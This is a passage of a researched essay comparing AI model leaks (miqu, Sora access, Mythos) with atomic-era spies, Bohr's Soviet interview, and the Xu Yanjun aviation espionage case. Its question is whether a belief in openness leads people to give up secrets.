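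This last point is largely true. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that users had already copied it and put it back online. But the fact that a model can't be recalled shows only that removing it achieves little. It doesn't justify the leak or give anyone a reason to leak the next model. Removal could still make a model harder for casual users to find, and other companies would see that Hugging Face takes their side.

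Another user, who said they were neither condemning nor condoning the leak, wrote that Llama 2 would not exist without the leak of the first LLaMA. The evidence does not establish this, but someone who believes that leaks push companies into openness can see a breach of confidence as a service to the field, and even to the company.

The opposite prediction, that companies would share less, is also hard to confirm. Willison (2024) noted in *Monday, 26th February 2024* that Mistral launched its new flagship, Mistral Large, only as an online service, four weeks after the leak. However, Mistral Medium had been closed before the leak, so this probably continued an existing policy. The company did not give up open weights. According to Willison, it promised in 2026 to publish the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, and in August Mistral AI announced a small open-weight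 safety model. Mistral may still have become choosier after the leak about which customers receive weights, but outsiders would have no way to see that.

A few people went on arguing outside the thread. On 7 February BarraHome opened a second report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, complaining that 152334H's copy was stolen from Mistral, and closed it the same day. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, the user wolfram, who made an enlarged version of miqu, offered a different defence, arguing that because developers train language models mostly on the public's writing, usually without asking, it's only fair that the public should have the models. Wolfram also believed that nobody can own the copyright in weights that a machine has produced. The fairness argument differs from Merton's norm, which concerns what scientists owe one another. It would apply even to a company that had never professed any belief in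 open science.

Wolfram still credited Mistral and urged people to use its newer official models. And 152334H, who had no evident right to license the weights, attached a licence that forbade others to merge them without permission. Evidently some people who shared the leak accepted some kinds of control over a model.

All of this comes from people who wanted to use miqu or wanted it gone. The leaker took no identifiable part in the debate. The employee may have shared these ideals, but may equally have wanted to show off an impressive model or please friends on a forum. The description "over-enthusiastic" fits any of these motives. It was also convenient for Mistral, because it made the breach sound like too much admiration for the product.

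### Mistral's mild response

Mensch opened a discussion titled "Might consider attribution" on the model's page but didn't ask for a takedown. Hugging Face recorded 106 comments on the discussion. Someone continued the joke by proposing an edit that added "Leaked from" above a large piece of ASCII art. About a year later, the original upload was still online, with 985 likes and comment threads such as distantquant's *You know what you have to do* (2024). Meta's lawyers, by contrast, had gone after copies of a script that only downloaded LLaMA.

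Mistral had little to gain from fighting the leak, because the model was old, copies had spread widely, and many of the people downloading it were the company's natural supporters. The leak also served as advertising, because observers reasoned that if an obsolete model could do this well, the next one might equal GPT-4.

The episode may make leaking look safer and more acceptable than it is, because people who hear about it mostly hear about the joke. A later leaker could infer that a company with a reputation for openness will laugh off a breach. That would be risky, because nobody outside the companies knows whether the employee lost their job or the customer lost its access, consequences that would normally be kept private. Mistral might also have reacted very differently if the leaked model had been its current best.

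### The artists who opened up Sora

On 26 November 2024 a group of artists put a page on Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora, which OpenAI had not yet released. They were among roughly 300 people to whom OpenAI had given early access. Some of them signed an open letter, Elwes, Akten and colleagues' *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*.

The artists shared access to Sora, so Artnet's report that they had leaked its code is misleading. The developer Tibor Blaho examined the page and found that it passed users' requests to OpenAI's own computers with a fixed set of login credentials, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). The weights never left OpenAI. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that this was much less serious than a leak of the model itself. OpenAI cut off the page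 after three hours by suspending access for all its early testers. By then users had made 217 videos, according to *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (2024) by the artist Jake Elwes. Mistral could not have cut off access to miqu in this way, because its customer held the weights.

The letter is mainly a complaint about labour and publicity. The artists objected that hundreds of them were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A select few would have their films screened, for what the letter called minimal compensation. OpenAI also required its approval before the artists could share any video. They concluded that the company was using them for "art washing", to advertise Sora as artist-friendly. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024) also treated unpaid work as central to the dispute.

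Openness comes second, near the end, where the artists said they hoped OpenAI would become "more open, more artist friendly" and recommended open-source video tools without gatekeepers. When Artnet asked whether a public release of Sora would settle their complaint about gatekeeping, the group declined to answer. In December Elwes also argued that a company that takes artists' copyrighted work without permission can hardly expect artists to respect its property. This resembles wolfram's defence of miqu, but Elwes was arguing from a personal grievance.

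OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that it gave artists free access, grants and other support. Testers did not have to use the tool or send feedback, but they had to use it responsibly and not share confidential details. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI’s Sora reportedly leaked by protesting artists* (2024) reported that more than 600 people had signed the letter by the next day. That was about twice the number of testers, so many signatories must have been sympathisers without access to the tool.

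Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, called the leak "deeply ironic", since OpenAI had begun as a company that promised open research. Like Meta's description of LLaMA as open science, that promise gave critics a standard to judge the company by. The Sora artists are weak evidence, though, that such a promise could turn someone into a secret source, because they wanted to embarrass OpenAI in public and knowingly gave up their own access to do it. Quietly giving their credentials to a rival or a foreign intelligence service would not have achieved that.

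### Customers, contractors and testers

A developer can vet its own staff, monitor their computers and appeal to their loyalty. It has much less influence over a customer's employee or an unpaid tester, who may feel no obligation to it. Someone seeking an unreleased model could therefore approach these outsiders as well as the developer's own staff.

A case from April 2026 shows how much access to a model can lie outside the company that made it. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to about 40 companies because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. Drawing on a Bloomberg report, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that members of a private chat group used it without permission on the day Anthropic announced it. The group used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's location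 from details of Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from another company. David Lindner, a security executive, thought that thousands of people probably had legitimate access at the approved companies, which made a breach nearly inevitable.

A member of the group told Bloomberg that they were interested in "playing around with new models", Gizmodo reported. The group kept the access to itself and did not mention openness. Similar curiosity may explain the miqu leak too. Lindner added that China must already have breached Mythos if a random chat group could, but he offered no direct evidence.

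## Why atomic scientists who favoured openness acted differently

Nobody has established why people leaked LLaMA and miqu, but several physicists who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union in the 1940s explained their motives, in confessions or in old age. Some of their colleagues also thought that no single country should own such knowledge, yet are not known to have spied, which suggests that the belief alone was not enough to make someone a spy. In a rare documented case, Soviet intelligence targeted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr because he believed in scientific exchange. He gave its envoy little more than a published report and a plea for international control of the bomb.

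### What three spies gave, and why

Alan Nunn May, a British nuclear physicist, joined an Anglo-Canadian atomic laboratory in Montreal at the end of 1943. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with about a hundred secret documents. They exposed Nunn May as a Soviet source.

The following February, Nunn May confessed to giving a Soviet contact general information about atomic energy and two microscopic samples of uranium. The Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control group founded by atomic scientists, quoted his reasons in its newsletter in 1994. He wanted to make sure that the development of atomic energy "was not confined to U.S.A.", and he saw spying as "a contribution I could make to the safety of mankind". His contact gave him about $200 and a bottle of whisky, which he said he accepted against his will.

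It is less clear how his spying began, because Nunn May changed his story. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) compares the versions using the files of MI5, Britain's security service. In 1949 Nunn May told an MI5 interrogator that somebody had recruited him a few hours before he left for Canada. Shortly before he died in 2003, he said it had started in 1942, when he belonged to the British Communist Party. He had read an American report that Germany might build radioactive "dirty" bombs, and he used his contacts to warn the Soviets. They then treated him as an available source and approached him in Canada. On this later account, he volunteered the first disclosure and Soviet intelligence asked for the rest. He also admitted he had lent the agent secret reports from the laboratory's library for copying, because "it seemed to me that they ought to be informed".

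His union, the Association of Scientific Workers, defended him on grounds of openness, arguing that he had acted on the principle that "fundamental scientific data" should go to a fighting ally. But according to Gouzenko's evidence, he also supplied information on an electronic device that the US Navy used against Japanese suicide planes, which was not fundamental science. The writer Rebecca West doubted his motive because he had advised the Soviets against recruiting another British communist, partly on the grounds that the man was indiscreet. But any spy might do that to avoid arrest, whatever his beliefs about science.

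Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and a communist, took British citizenship and worked on the bomb in Britain and then at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed it. His signed confession of January 1950, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, describes how his spying grew. At first he meant only to let the Soviet authorities know that the project existed. When they asked for more, he began by giving them mainly his own results. At Los Alamos he disclosed the principle of the plutonium bomb, an act he called "the worst I have done". Later he grew uneasy and held some things back, but he did not stop until 1949.

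Fuchs volunteered his services in 1942, according to the National Archives' summary of his MI5 file, and his handlers then turned a limited offer into a much larger one. This fits Burkett's description of how small early agreements grow into recruitment, though a confessing spy has a reason to say that others drew him in gradually.

Fuchs's explanation was mostly about the Soviet Union. He said he had had "complete confidence in Russian policy" and had believed the Western Allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia destroy each other. By the later 1940s he disapproved of much that the Soviet government did, but he still thought it would build a new world. He refused the $1,500 his courier offered him. Time's *Return of the Traitor* reports that he told his interrogators he could live among British friends while betraying their secrets because he kept his loyalties in separate compartments,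 which he called "controlled schizophrenia". He was an ideological spy of the kind Burkett describes, but his ideology was communism.

Theodore Hall came closest to making a case for shared knowledge. He looked for a Soviet contact himself rather than being recruited. In late 1944, as a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, he arranged to meet his former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, and gave him a written description of implosion, a way of setting off a bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. Sax took it to a Soviet officer in New York. Hall supplied more details twice in 1945, according to *Bombshell*, a 1997 book by Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel described in *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years*, an Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review.

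Hall gave a written statement for the book in which he admitted no specific act of espionage. He said that in 1944 he had worried about "the dangers of an American monopoly" on atomic weapons, particularly if a depression followed the war. The Nuclear Museum adds that he thought countries should share atomic information. But fear of a monopoly is different from a belief in open science, and it leads to different actions. A monopoly ends once one other country has the bomb, so giving the information secretly to Moscow would be enough, whereas someone who thought the knowledge belonged to everybody would have had to publish it.

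### Bohr's case for an open world

Bohr, who spent part of the war advising the physicists at Los Alamos, wanted more openness than the spies did, because he wanted every country to open its laboratories, including the Soviet Union. Wellerstein (2012) explains in *What Bohr told Beria* that Bohr thought the free exchange of scientists and their findings would make a secret nuclear arms race impossible. A treaty against atomic weapons does little if a country can break it unnoticed, but openness would work as a form of inspection, because a bomb programme is hard to hide when foreign scientists can visit freely. In August 1945 Bohr wrote that no control could be effective without full access to scientific information and international supervision of dangerous work.

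Giving American designs to Moscow would not have advanced this plan, because the Soviet Union would have learned about the American programme while its own stayed hidden.

Bohr took the idea to Franklin Roosevelt, who showed some interest, and to Winston Churchill, who was alarmed. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that officials should investigate Bohr and make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill suggested confining him, or at least making him see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", Brown reports. No evidence shows that Bohr had leaked anything. Churchill had concluded from Bohr's opinions that Bohr might give secrets away, and a year later Soviet intelligence based an operation on much the same reasoning.

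The plan had an obvious weakness because Stalin's government depended on secrecy. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, helped draft an American proposal for international control in 1946 and later said that nobody at the time could have been confident of Soviet agreement. A scientist could therefore share Bohr's aims and still decide that open argument was hopeless. Bohr kept arguing, and in 1950 published an open letter to the United Nations, which Aaserud treats as representative of his political work.

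### Terletsky's visit to Copenhagen

In November 1945 Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police and oversaw the Soviet bomb project, reported to Stalin on an attempt to question Niels Bohr. In *Beria's Cover Memo to Stalin on Niels Bohr*, Beria (1945) wrote that Bohr was known as a "staunch supporter of the international exchange of scientific achievements", and that this had given grounds for sending a group to Copenhagen to get information about the bomb from him. The group claimed to be looking for equipment the Germans had taken from Soviet laboratories. One member, the physicist Yakov Terletsky, visited Bohr's institute on 14 and 16 November. He presented himself as an admirer who happened to be passing through, and told Bohr that people at Moscow University still remembered his lectures warmly.

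According to an article by the historian Alexei Kojevnikov in the FAS newsletter, Terletsky also carried a letter from Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist who corresponded with Bohr, and asked his questions in Kapitza's name. This made the visit look like normal contact between colleagues. Terletsky knew almost nothing about nuclear physics. Soviet atomic scientists had given him a 90-minute lecture and a list of questions to memorize. Wellerstein thinks Beria wanted a novice because an expert's questions might have shown Bohr how much the Soviets already knew.

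Bohr took precautions when Terletsky asked to see him. He told Danish and British security officials about the request, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Physicists Refute Charges That Icons Helped Soviets Build Nuclear Bomb* (1994). His son Aage, also a physicist, was present at the meeting. Bohr gave Terletsky a copy of the Smyth Report, an official history of the American bomb project. The US government had released it on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, as Wellerstein's *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) recounts.

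*The Interrogation of Niels Bohr* (1945), the Soviet record of the conversation in the Digital Archive, lists 22 questions and Bohr's answers. Asked how the Americans had obtained uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, Bohr said they used two methods, diffusion and mass spectrographs. Both are in the Smyth Report. Terletsky then asked how many neutrons each splitting atom releases, which physicists need to know to calculate how much material will sustain an explosive chain reaction. Bohr answered "more than 2". When Terletsky asked for exact figures, Bohr said he couldn't give them and that the precise value did not matter. Wellerstein is certain that Bohr knew the figure and knew that it mattered. The Smyth Report put the number, as scientists understood it in 1940, at between one and three. Bohr's answer added very little to this, since a chain reaction obviously worked.

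Some of Bohr's answers were misleading. He said he didn't know what the bombs dropped on Japan were made of, which Wellerstein thinks was a lie. Asked whether the bomb relied on compressing its material, he said there was no need for that, although he had helped Los Alamos with the implosion bomb, which depends on compression. It is hard to be sure he meant to deceive, because Terletsky and his interpreter wrote down the answers from memory and the wording of this exchange is confused. Bohr also passed on hearsay, such as a claim that workers removed plutonium from American reactors about once a week.

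Bohr spoke longest when Terletsky asked about defence against atomic bombs. He said the only defence was international control, together with the exchange of scientific discoveries. He claimed that every scientist who had worked on the bomb was indignant that a group of politicians had taken possession of it. Wellerstein doubts that Bohr was naive enough to miss who was behind the visit, and suspects that he was trying to persuade them too. If so, the elicitation did not succeed, because Bohr knew what the conversation was for. The approach got him to talk, but mostly about the policy he already advocated in public.

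Terletsky later recalled Bohr saying that every country should have atomic bombs, with Russia next, because their spread would guarantee peace. This differs from the record made at the time and is closer to Hall's reasoning than to a plan for international control. If Terletsky remembered correctly, Bohr would have welcomed a Soviet bomb but still declined to help build it.

### Did Bohr help the Soviet bomb?

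Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, assessed the interview in *Kurchatov's Evaluation of Niels Bohr's Questioning* (1945). He wrote that Bohr had given definite answers about the main directions of the work, and that his answer about uranium-235 had completely satisfied the physicist who asked. Kurchatov thought one remark deserved further analysis, but he reported no useful answers to the questions that asked for specific data and constants.

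*Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* takes this assessment as proof that the mission obtained the missing information for a bomb. That is hard to believe, because Fuchs and Hall had already supplied the principle of implosion, which Bohr had dismissed as unnecessary. In October, before leaving for Copenhagen, Terletsky had noted in his diary that his department held some ten thousand pages of secret reports, mostly American. Bohr may have reassured the Soviets that the Smyth Report was reliable, which would have been useful to people who suspected a trick. Wellerstein suggests instead that Kurchatov took a favourable tone to keep Beria happy with everyone involved.

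In 1994 the visit became part of a much larger accusation. Pavel Sudoplatov, who had headed the secret-police department that sent Terletsky, published a memoir, *Special Tasks*, with his son and the American couple Jerrold and Leona Schecter. It charged that Oppenheimer and two other leading scientists on the American project, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, had knowingly helped Soviet intelligence. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, it said that Bohr "helped strengthen their own inclinations to share nuclear secrets". Sudoplatov also wrote that a Soviet reactor would not start in the spring of 1946, and that Terletsky showed Bohr a drawing and Bohr pointed to the fault.

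The reactor story can't be right. Terletsky met Bohr in November 1945, but Kojevnikov pointed out that the building for the first Soviet reactor was not ready until June 1946. When Kojevnikov interviewed Terletsky, he mentioned no drawing and considered the mission a failure. Aage Bohr denied that there was a drawing. Beria's report to Stalin, which Sudoplatov himself prepared, contains nothing about a faulty reactor.

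A letter in The New York Review of Books defended the memoir by citing Russian archives. It said that Bohr and Terletsky had met three times, first at the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen, and that Kurchatov had valued the results. A third meeting would not make the memoir's story credible, because the reactor in it did not exist. Sudoplatov produced no document naming the other scientists he accused. In May 1994 the Russian foreign intelligence service said that the allegations about Fermi, Szilard and Oppenheimer "do not correspond to reality". Intelligence services have reasons to mislead people about their sources, so this denial is weaker evidence than the date of the reactor building.

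Sudoplatov made a milder claim in the filmed interviews behind the book. He said these scientists "were not our agents" but sympathisers who did not want one country to control the bomb. FAS objected that he could not tell committed communists, who wanted the Soviet Union to have the bomb, from scientists who wanted governments to cooperate. FAS was hardly neutral, since it had campaigned for international control from the start. But its objection is a good one, because Sudoplatov treated an opinion about how the world should handle atomic energy as a willingness to hand over secrets.

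Oppenheimer had turned down an appeal to share. In late 1942 or early 1943, his friend Haakon Chevalier told him of an engineer who thought that the Americans and Soviets, as "brothers in arms", ought to exchange strategic information. The American Institute of Physics reports that, by Chevalier's later account, Oppenheimer was shocked and considered the idea "frightful if not treasonable".

### Scientists who shared through unofficial channels

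Many others shared the spies' view that the official limits were too strict. Brown describes how scientists who were not communists also passed atomic knowledge between countries by unofficial routes. In July 1944 the French scientists in Montreal arranged for Charles de Gaulle, who was visiting Canada, to learn the basic facts about the American bomb project. They chose Jules Guéron to tell him because he was the only one of them who had not signed Britain's Official Secrets Act. They evidently took signing such a promise seriously, much as Stallman did when he refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement, even though they were evading the promise's purpose.

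At the end of 1945 Lew Kowarski, another of the French group, asked John Cockcroft, the head of the laboratory, which papers he could take home. Cockcroft told him to take no written documents, but added that a little notebook hardly counted, and pointed to a thick one of his own. Kowarski took all his laboratory books, which held data on a reactor and on plutonium production, to the French embassy in London. Cockcroft gave this advice while he was dealing with the consequences of Nunn May's exposure. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in America, wrote that autumn that they could not "go home with empty hands".

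These men were mostly trying to bring knowledge home to their own countries, so their conduct is weaker evidence that they believed in universal sharing than it may appear. It does show that respected scientists bent the rules and helped each other do so. The distinction between them and Nunn May was also partly political. France and the Soviet Union were both wartime allies, and General Leslie Groves, the American head of the bomb project, worried about leaks to the French too. But Kowarski asked the head of his laboratory first, while Nunn May hid his dealings from his superiors.

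Martin Deutsch, a scientist from Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs was perhaps the only one there who had acted on a theory that almost all of them accepted. Four decades later, he explained to FAS that most people had thought someone should tell the Russians that the bomb existed, because they would find out anyway and the secrecy would poison relations after the war. That is very close to what Fuchs said he first intended, though Deutsch spoke only of revealing that the bomb existed, not of handing over its design. This is one man's impression, but it suggests that the opinion was common in the laboratory where Fuchs and Hall spied.

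### Open argument and secret action

Bohr put his case to people who had the authority to accept or refuse it. During the war he had to do this privately because the project was secret, but he did not go behind the backs of the governments he worked with. The spies gave those governments no chance to refuse. At Nunn May's trial, the Attorney General acknowledged the general hope that the United Nations would make cooperation on atomic energy possible, but objected that Nunn May had claimed the right to decide for himself.

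The spies passed atomic knowledge covertly to a single state rather than sharing it with everyone. Their exposure made other governments more guarded, so any who spied to spread knowledge helped to restrict it among allies. In April 1946 Harry Truman refused to help Britain build an atomic energy plant, and many American officials saw the Nunn May case as an illustration of the danger of spreading atomic knowledge. *What's the context* (2020), by British government historians, describes the shock that the Fuchs case later gave to Anglo-American cooperation.

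Bohr was famous enough to get a hearing from a president, which a 19-year-old like Hall could not expect. But some scientists whose efforts failed did not spy either, so Bohr's fame may not be the only reason he argued openly. Szilard circulated a petition against using the bomb, and officials obstructed it by classifying it secret. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after concluding that Germany would not get a bomb, and was forbidden to tell his colleagues why. Neither is known to have given anything to the Soviet Union.

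Communist beliefs alone did not make a scientist a spy either. The British crystallographer Desmond Bernal was openly communist and did secret work throughout the war. MI5 considered the risk that he would pass information to the Communist Party, and reported in December 1943 that it had detected no leak. The known spies had political sympathies or fears, access to secrets, and a private route to Soviet intelligence, such as party contacts or, in Hall's case, a trusted friend.

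There were too few people to tell how much each of these things mattered, or what share of believers in openness would have spied if asked. The list of spies is also incomplete. Until 1995 the public knew of only two at Los Alamos, Fuchs and the technician David Greenglass. Decoded Soviet cables then identified Hall, and Klehr and Haynes (2019) traced a fourth in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*. Someone who spied purely out of a belief in shared science may have escaped notice.

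Bohr also had an easier choice than Nunn May, Fuchs or Hall. When Terletsky visited him, the war was over and the Smyth Report had been public since August 1945, so Bohr could give a colleague the report without betraying anyone.

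## The aviation engineer invited to lecture at a Chinese university

Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, used much the same cover that Terletsky had used with Bohr. In 2017 he and a university official brought an engineer from an American company to Nanjing to lecture, and Xu later asked him for the company's secrets. A jury convicted Xu in 2021, so court records describe the approach in unusual detail. They show how an academic lecture can hide an intelligence operation, but they are much weaker evidence that a belief in openness leads people to give up secrets. The engineer never claimed to believe in openness, and the FBI was directing his replies by the time Xu made his most explicit requests.

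### How Xu used visiting experts

Xu joined the ministry in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in Jiangsu province, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeals court's opinion in his case, describes how Xu and his colleagues invited aviation experts to China between 2013 and 2018. Chinese engineers told Xu beforehand what they wanted to know. They then met the visitor, and afterwards they assessed the value of the information and decided what to ask for next. Soviet physicists had similarly prepared Terletsky's questions, but they were not with him when he met Bohr.

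Xu usually called himself Qu Hui and claimed to work for a provincial science association. Before a December 2013 visit, he told a colleague that the "customer doesn't know our identities", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018).

### The invitation and the lecture

In March 2017 Chen Feng, an official at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, sent a LinkedIn request to an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati who helped design the casings around the fan blades of jet engines. GE made both the blades and the casings from carbon-based composites, which are lighter than metal, and no other company had managed to copy them. The engineer testified under his real name, but The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023) calls him Hua, part of his Chinese given name, because he asked the reporter to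 protect his identity.

Hua accepted the request without much thought. Days later Chen invited him to give a research talk and offered to pay his travel expenses. Many scientists and engineers of Chinese origin in the United States receive such invitations, so nothing about it was odd yet.

*Criminal Complaint* (Hull, 2018), an FBI agent's sworn statement, reports that on 10 May Chen suggested Hua cover the latest uses of GE's signature material and how engineers design and manufacture with it. This was the first sign Hua could see that his hosts were interested in GE in particular, but it was ambiguous, because any department that studies aircraft engines would be curious about the leading design. Hua told Chen that he could discuss composites only in general terms and could share nothing proprietary. On 15 May he received a message signed with Chen's name, and he had no way of knowing that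 it came from one of Xu's email accounts.

Hua's best warning was GE's rule that he ask permission to give the talk. He knew GE would refuse and did not ask. He also downloaded five GE training files to his own computer without authorisation, to save time on his slides. The files were export-controlled, so sending them abroad required a licence. Hua had therefore broken GE's rules, and had something to hide from the company, before he met any intelligence officer.

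In Nanjing, Chen introduced Hua to "Qu Hui", who gave him a box of tea and a business card and ate with him before and after the talk. On 2 June, Hua spoke to a few dozen students and staff. When a student asked about the structure of a material in one of his pictures, Hua replied that the structure was GE's proprietary information. Chen then handed Hua $3,500 in cash for his plane ticket and the lecture. Hua understood that the money came from Qu's association, not the university. This was another weak sign, since outside bodies often sponsor academic visits.

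Hua then realised he had left his slides, some with GE's logo, on a university computer. He asked his hosts to delete them and sent an edited version with several images removed. Prosecutors said the talk included details of GE's engines, while The New York Times reports that Hua disclosed no trade secrets in it. Xu invited him to return the following year.

### From a second lecture to a company laptop

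On 1 November 2017, GE security officers and the FBI questioned Hua about the trip. He first said he had only visited friends and family. Hull recalled in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026) that Hua took nearly eight hours to acknowledge that some of what he had done was illegal. Hua agreed to help the FBI pursue the people who had approached him, and prosecutors agreed not to charge him.

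From then on the FBI controlled Hua's side of the correspondence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison for Espionage* describes agents posing as Hua, but according to Hull and The New York Times, Hua sent the messages himself at the FBI's direction. Agents had searched Xu's online accounts and learned that he detested his supervisor, so they gave Hua a difficult boss to complain about.

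Hua offered to lecture again. In early January 2018 Xu replied that he would ask a research department "what technology is desired" and tell Hua what to prepare. This changed the nature of the visit, because a lecturer normally offers what he knows and is free to share, whereas Xu was now going to supply a list of what other people wanted. On 23 January Hua wrote, at the FBI's direction, that he feared losing his job and was collecting as much information as he could. Xu encouraged him, and his requests grew over the next seven weeks:

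- On 23 January he asked for information on "system specification, design process", which concerns how GE applies research to engine production. When Hua said that GE's computers might block the email, Xu suggested that sending it directly from the company might be inappropriate.
- On 4 February, after receiving a GE document marked as proprietary, he sent a list of technical questions about composite fan blades and their casings.
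- On 5 February he asked for a directory of the files on Hua's work computer and explained how to make one.
- On 28 February he asked Hua to bring the computer to a meeting in Europe, and whether the files could be copied off it.
- On 10 March he told Hua to download more data, adding that "Anything design related would work."

GE was cooperating with the FBI. It had altered the document and stripped the directory of anything sensitive.

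In February, Hua warned Xu that some of his questions involved GE's commercial secrets. Xu's response is the best place to draw the line between an exchange and a theft. Someone who wanted a legitimate exchange would have dropped those questions, but Xu said they would discuss the matter in person. The directory was even more revealing, because it had no use in preparing a lecture. Hull called it essentially a menu of the files on Hua's computer.

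Any engineer in Hua's position could have seen these signs. The correspondence is good evidence of what Xu wanted, but it doesn't show much about how well his method worked, because Hua was already working for the FBI, which suspected that Qu was an intelligence officer. On his own, Hua might have stopped replying, or he might have kept giving a little more each time, as Fuchs described doing.

According to Hull, Xu planned to collect the laptop in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris. The FBI insisted on Brussels because Belgium had agreed to help and had a similar law on economic espionage. Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague there on 1 April 2018, near the café where he expected to meet Hua. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and many blank memory cards. Investigators also found photographs of Hua and his family, and a photograph of a handwritten page of questions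 about GE's fan blades.

### The defence of lawful exchange

Belgium extradited Xu that October, making him the first Chinese intelligence officer sent to the United States for trial. At his 2021 trial in Cincinnati, his lawyers argued that he had wanted an academic exchange and open-source information, not trade secrets. They said he had been tricked and had become a "pawn" in the rivalry between China and the United States. WCPO's *Was alleged spy an unfortunate pawn in trade war* reported that his lawyer Ralph Kohnen told jurors they had to understand Xu's culture. The defence planned to call experts on Chinese culture, intelligence and technology, but WCPO's *I know spying when I see it and this is spying* reported that it called no witnesses.

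The defence was right that the FBI had offered Xu a source who seemed eager to collect GE's files. But Xu decided what to ask that source for, and some of the evidence against him was older than the FBI's operation. In 2016 he had recorded himself telling a professor at the Nanjing university that his leadership wanted materials on the American F-22 fighter. Another recording is very hard to reconcile with an interest in open exchange. In it, he told Chinese engineers that experts abroad would find it hard to take "large batches of materials" because their companies' security was so tight.

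On 5 November 2021 the jury convicted Xu on all four counts. Two were for conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage, which is the theft of trade secrets for a foreign state's benefit, and two were for conspiring and attempting to steal trade secrets. Because the charges were conspiracy and attempt, prosecutors did not have to prove that he had obtained any of GE's secrets.

Judge Timothy Black sentenced Xu to 20 years in November 2022. Welsh-Huggins (2022), in *Chinese spy convicted of trying to steal U.S. aircraft trade secrets*, reported that prosecutors had asked for 25. Xu's lawyers still maintained that the case concerned a legal exchange of trade information, and thought he had already served enough time. The sentence depended partly on how much harm Xu had intended. Black put this at about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1% of GE's commercial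 engine business for one year. Hull told SpyCast that GE estimated losing the contents of Hua's laptop would have cost it $1.42 billion in salaries, testing and information.

Xu appealed, but *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024) upheld his conviction and sentence on 24 July 2024. The court issued an amended opinion with the same result on 30 August. Most of the appeal did not concern academic exchange. Xu argued that the conspiracy charges combined separate crimes, that a former CIA officer had improperly told the jury what Xu intended, and that the sentence was unreasonable.

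The judges addressed the lawful-exchange defence when they weighed the other evidence of Xu's intent. Xu had used an alias and a cover story, warned Hua not to send sensitive material from his GE email, and told him to choose a meeting place where his colleagues would not see him. The court reasoned that Xu would not have needed these precautions if he had wanted only open-source information. The alias is the least convincing evidence, since an intelligence officer might hide his job even when collecting public material. Hiding the exchange from GE is much harder to explain innocently.

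Xu did not serve his full sentence because President Joe Biden granted him clemency on 22 November 2024, according to Fox News' *Biden commutes nearly 1,500 sentences, pardons 39*. The clemency was part of the prisoner exchange reported in *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years as US returns 4 people* (Tucker, Madhani and Lee, 2024), so it does not suggest that anyone had come to accept his defence. GE had fired Hua by then, and Hua's agreement with prosecutors bars him from working in aviation again.

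### Recognition, money and ties to China

Hua told The New York Times that he felt honoured by the invitation. He had once hoped to become a professor. He grew up poor in a small village and was the only child of his generation there to go to college, so recognition in China meant a great deal to him. The free trip also let him attend a nephew's wedding and a college reunion. He did not say that he thought GE's methods should be public, although he had reasons to present himself well and a belief in open science would have been a respectable motive. His refusal to answer the student's question also suggests that he accepted GE's right to keep secrets, even if he was careless with them.

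Money seems to have been secondary for Hua, who received his fee after the talk. It mattered more to Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell in Phoenix. Protothema's *A Chinese spy wanted GE's secrets but the US got China's instead* (2022), which reprints the opening of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, reports that Gau had given talks at the same university years earlier. A man called Zha arranged his airfare and paid for a Yangtze cruise for him and his mother. When Zha offered him money for information about specific Honeywell projects, Gau ignored the request, and the invitations stopped.

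Zha contacted Gau again in 2014 and introduced him to Xu two years later. Xu insisted on giving Gau $3,000 in cash, which Gau tried to return but eventually accepted. In 2017 Gau emailed slides containing sensitive design data and gave a private lecture to engineers and officials in a hotel room. "Because of the payment, I felt obligated," he later told a judge. He pleaded guilty to exporting controlled information without a licence. Gau had turned down an explicit offer to buy secrets, but he found it harder to refuse once he had accepted money. His case is better evidence than Hua's that the method could work, because he handed over real technical data.

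Xu adapted his approach to each person. He arranged help for the parents of an engineer at the aircraft company Fokker after they lost their home to a development project. He approached a Boeing computer specialist by mentioning the man's father, an academic in China, and repeatedly offered to pay for the specialist's flights. The specialist, whose actual expertise was project management, broke off contact when he realised that Xu was not really interested in that subject.

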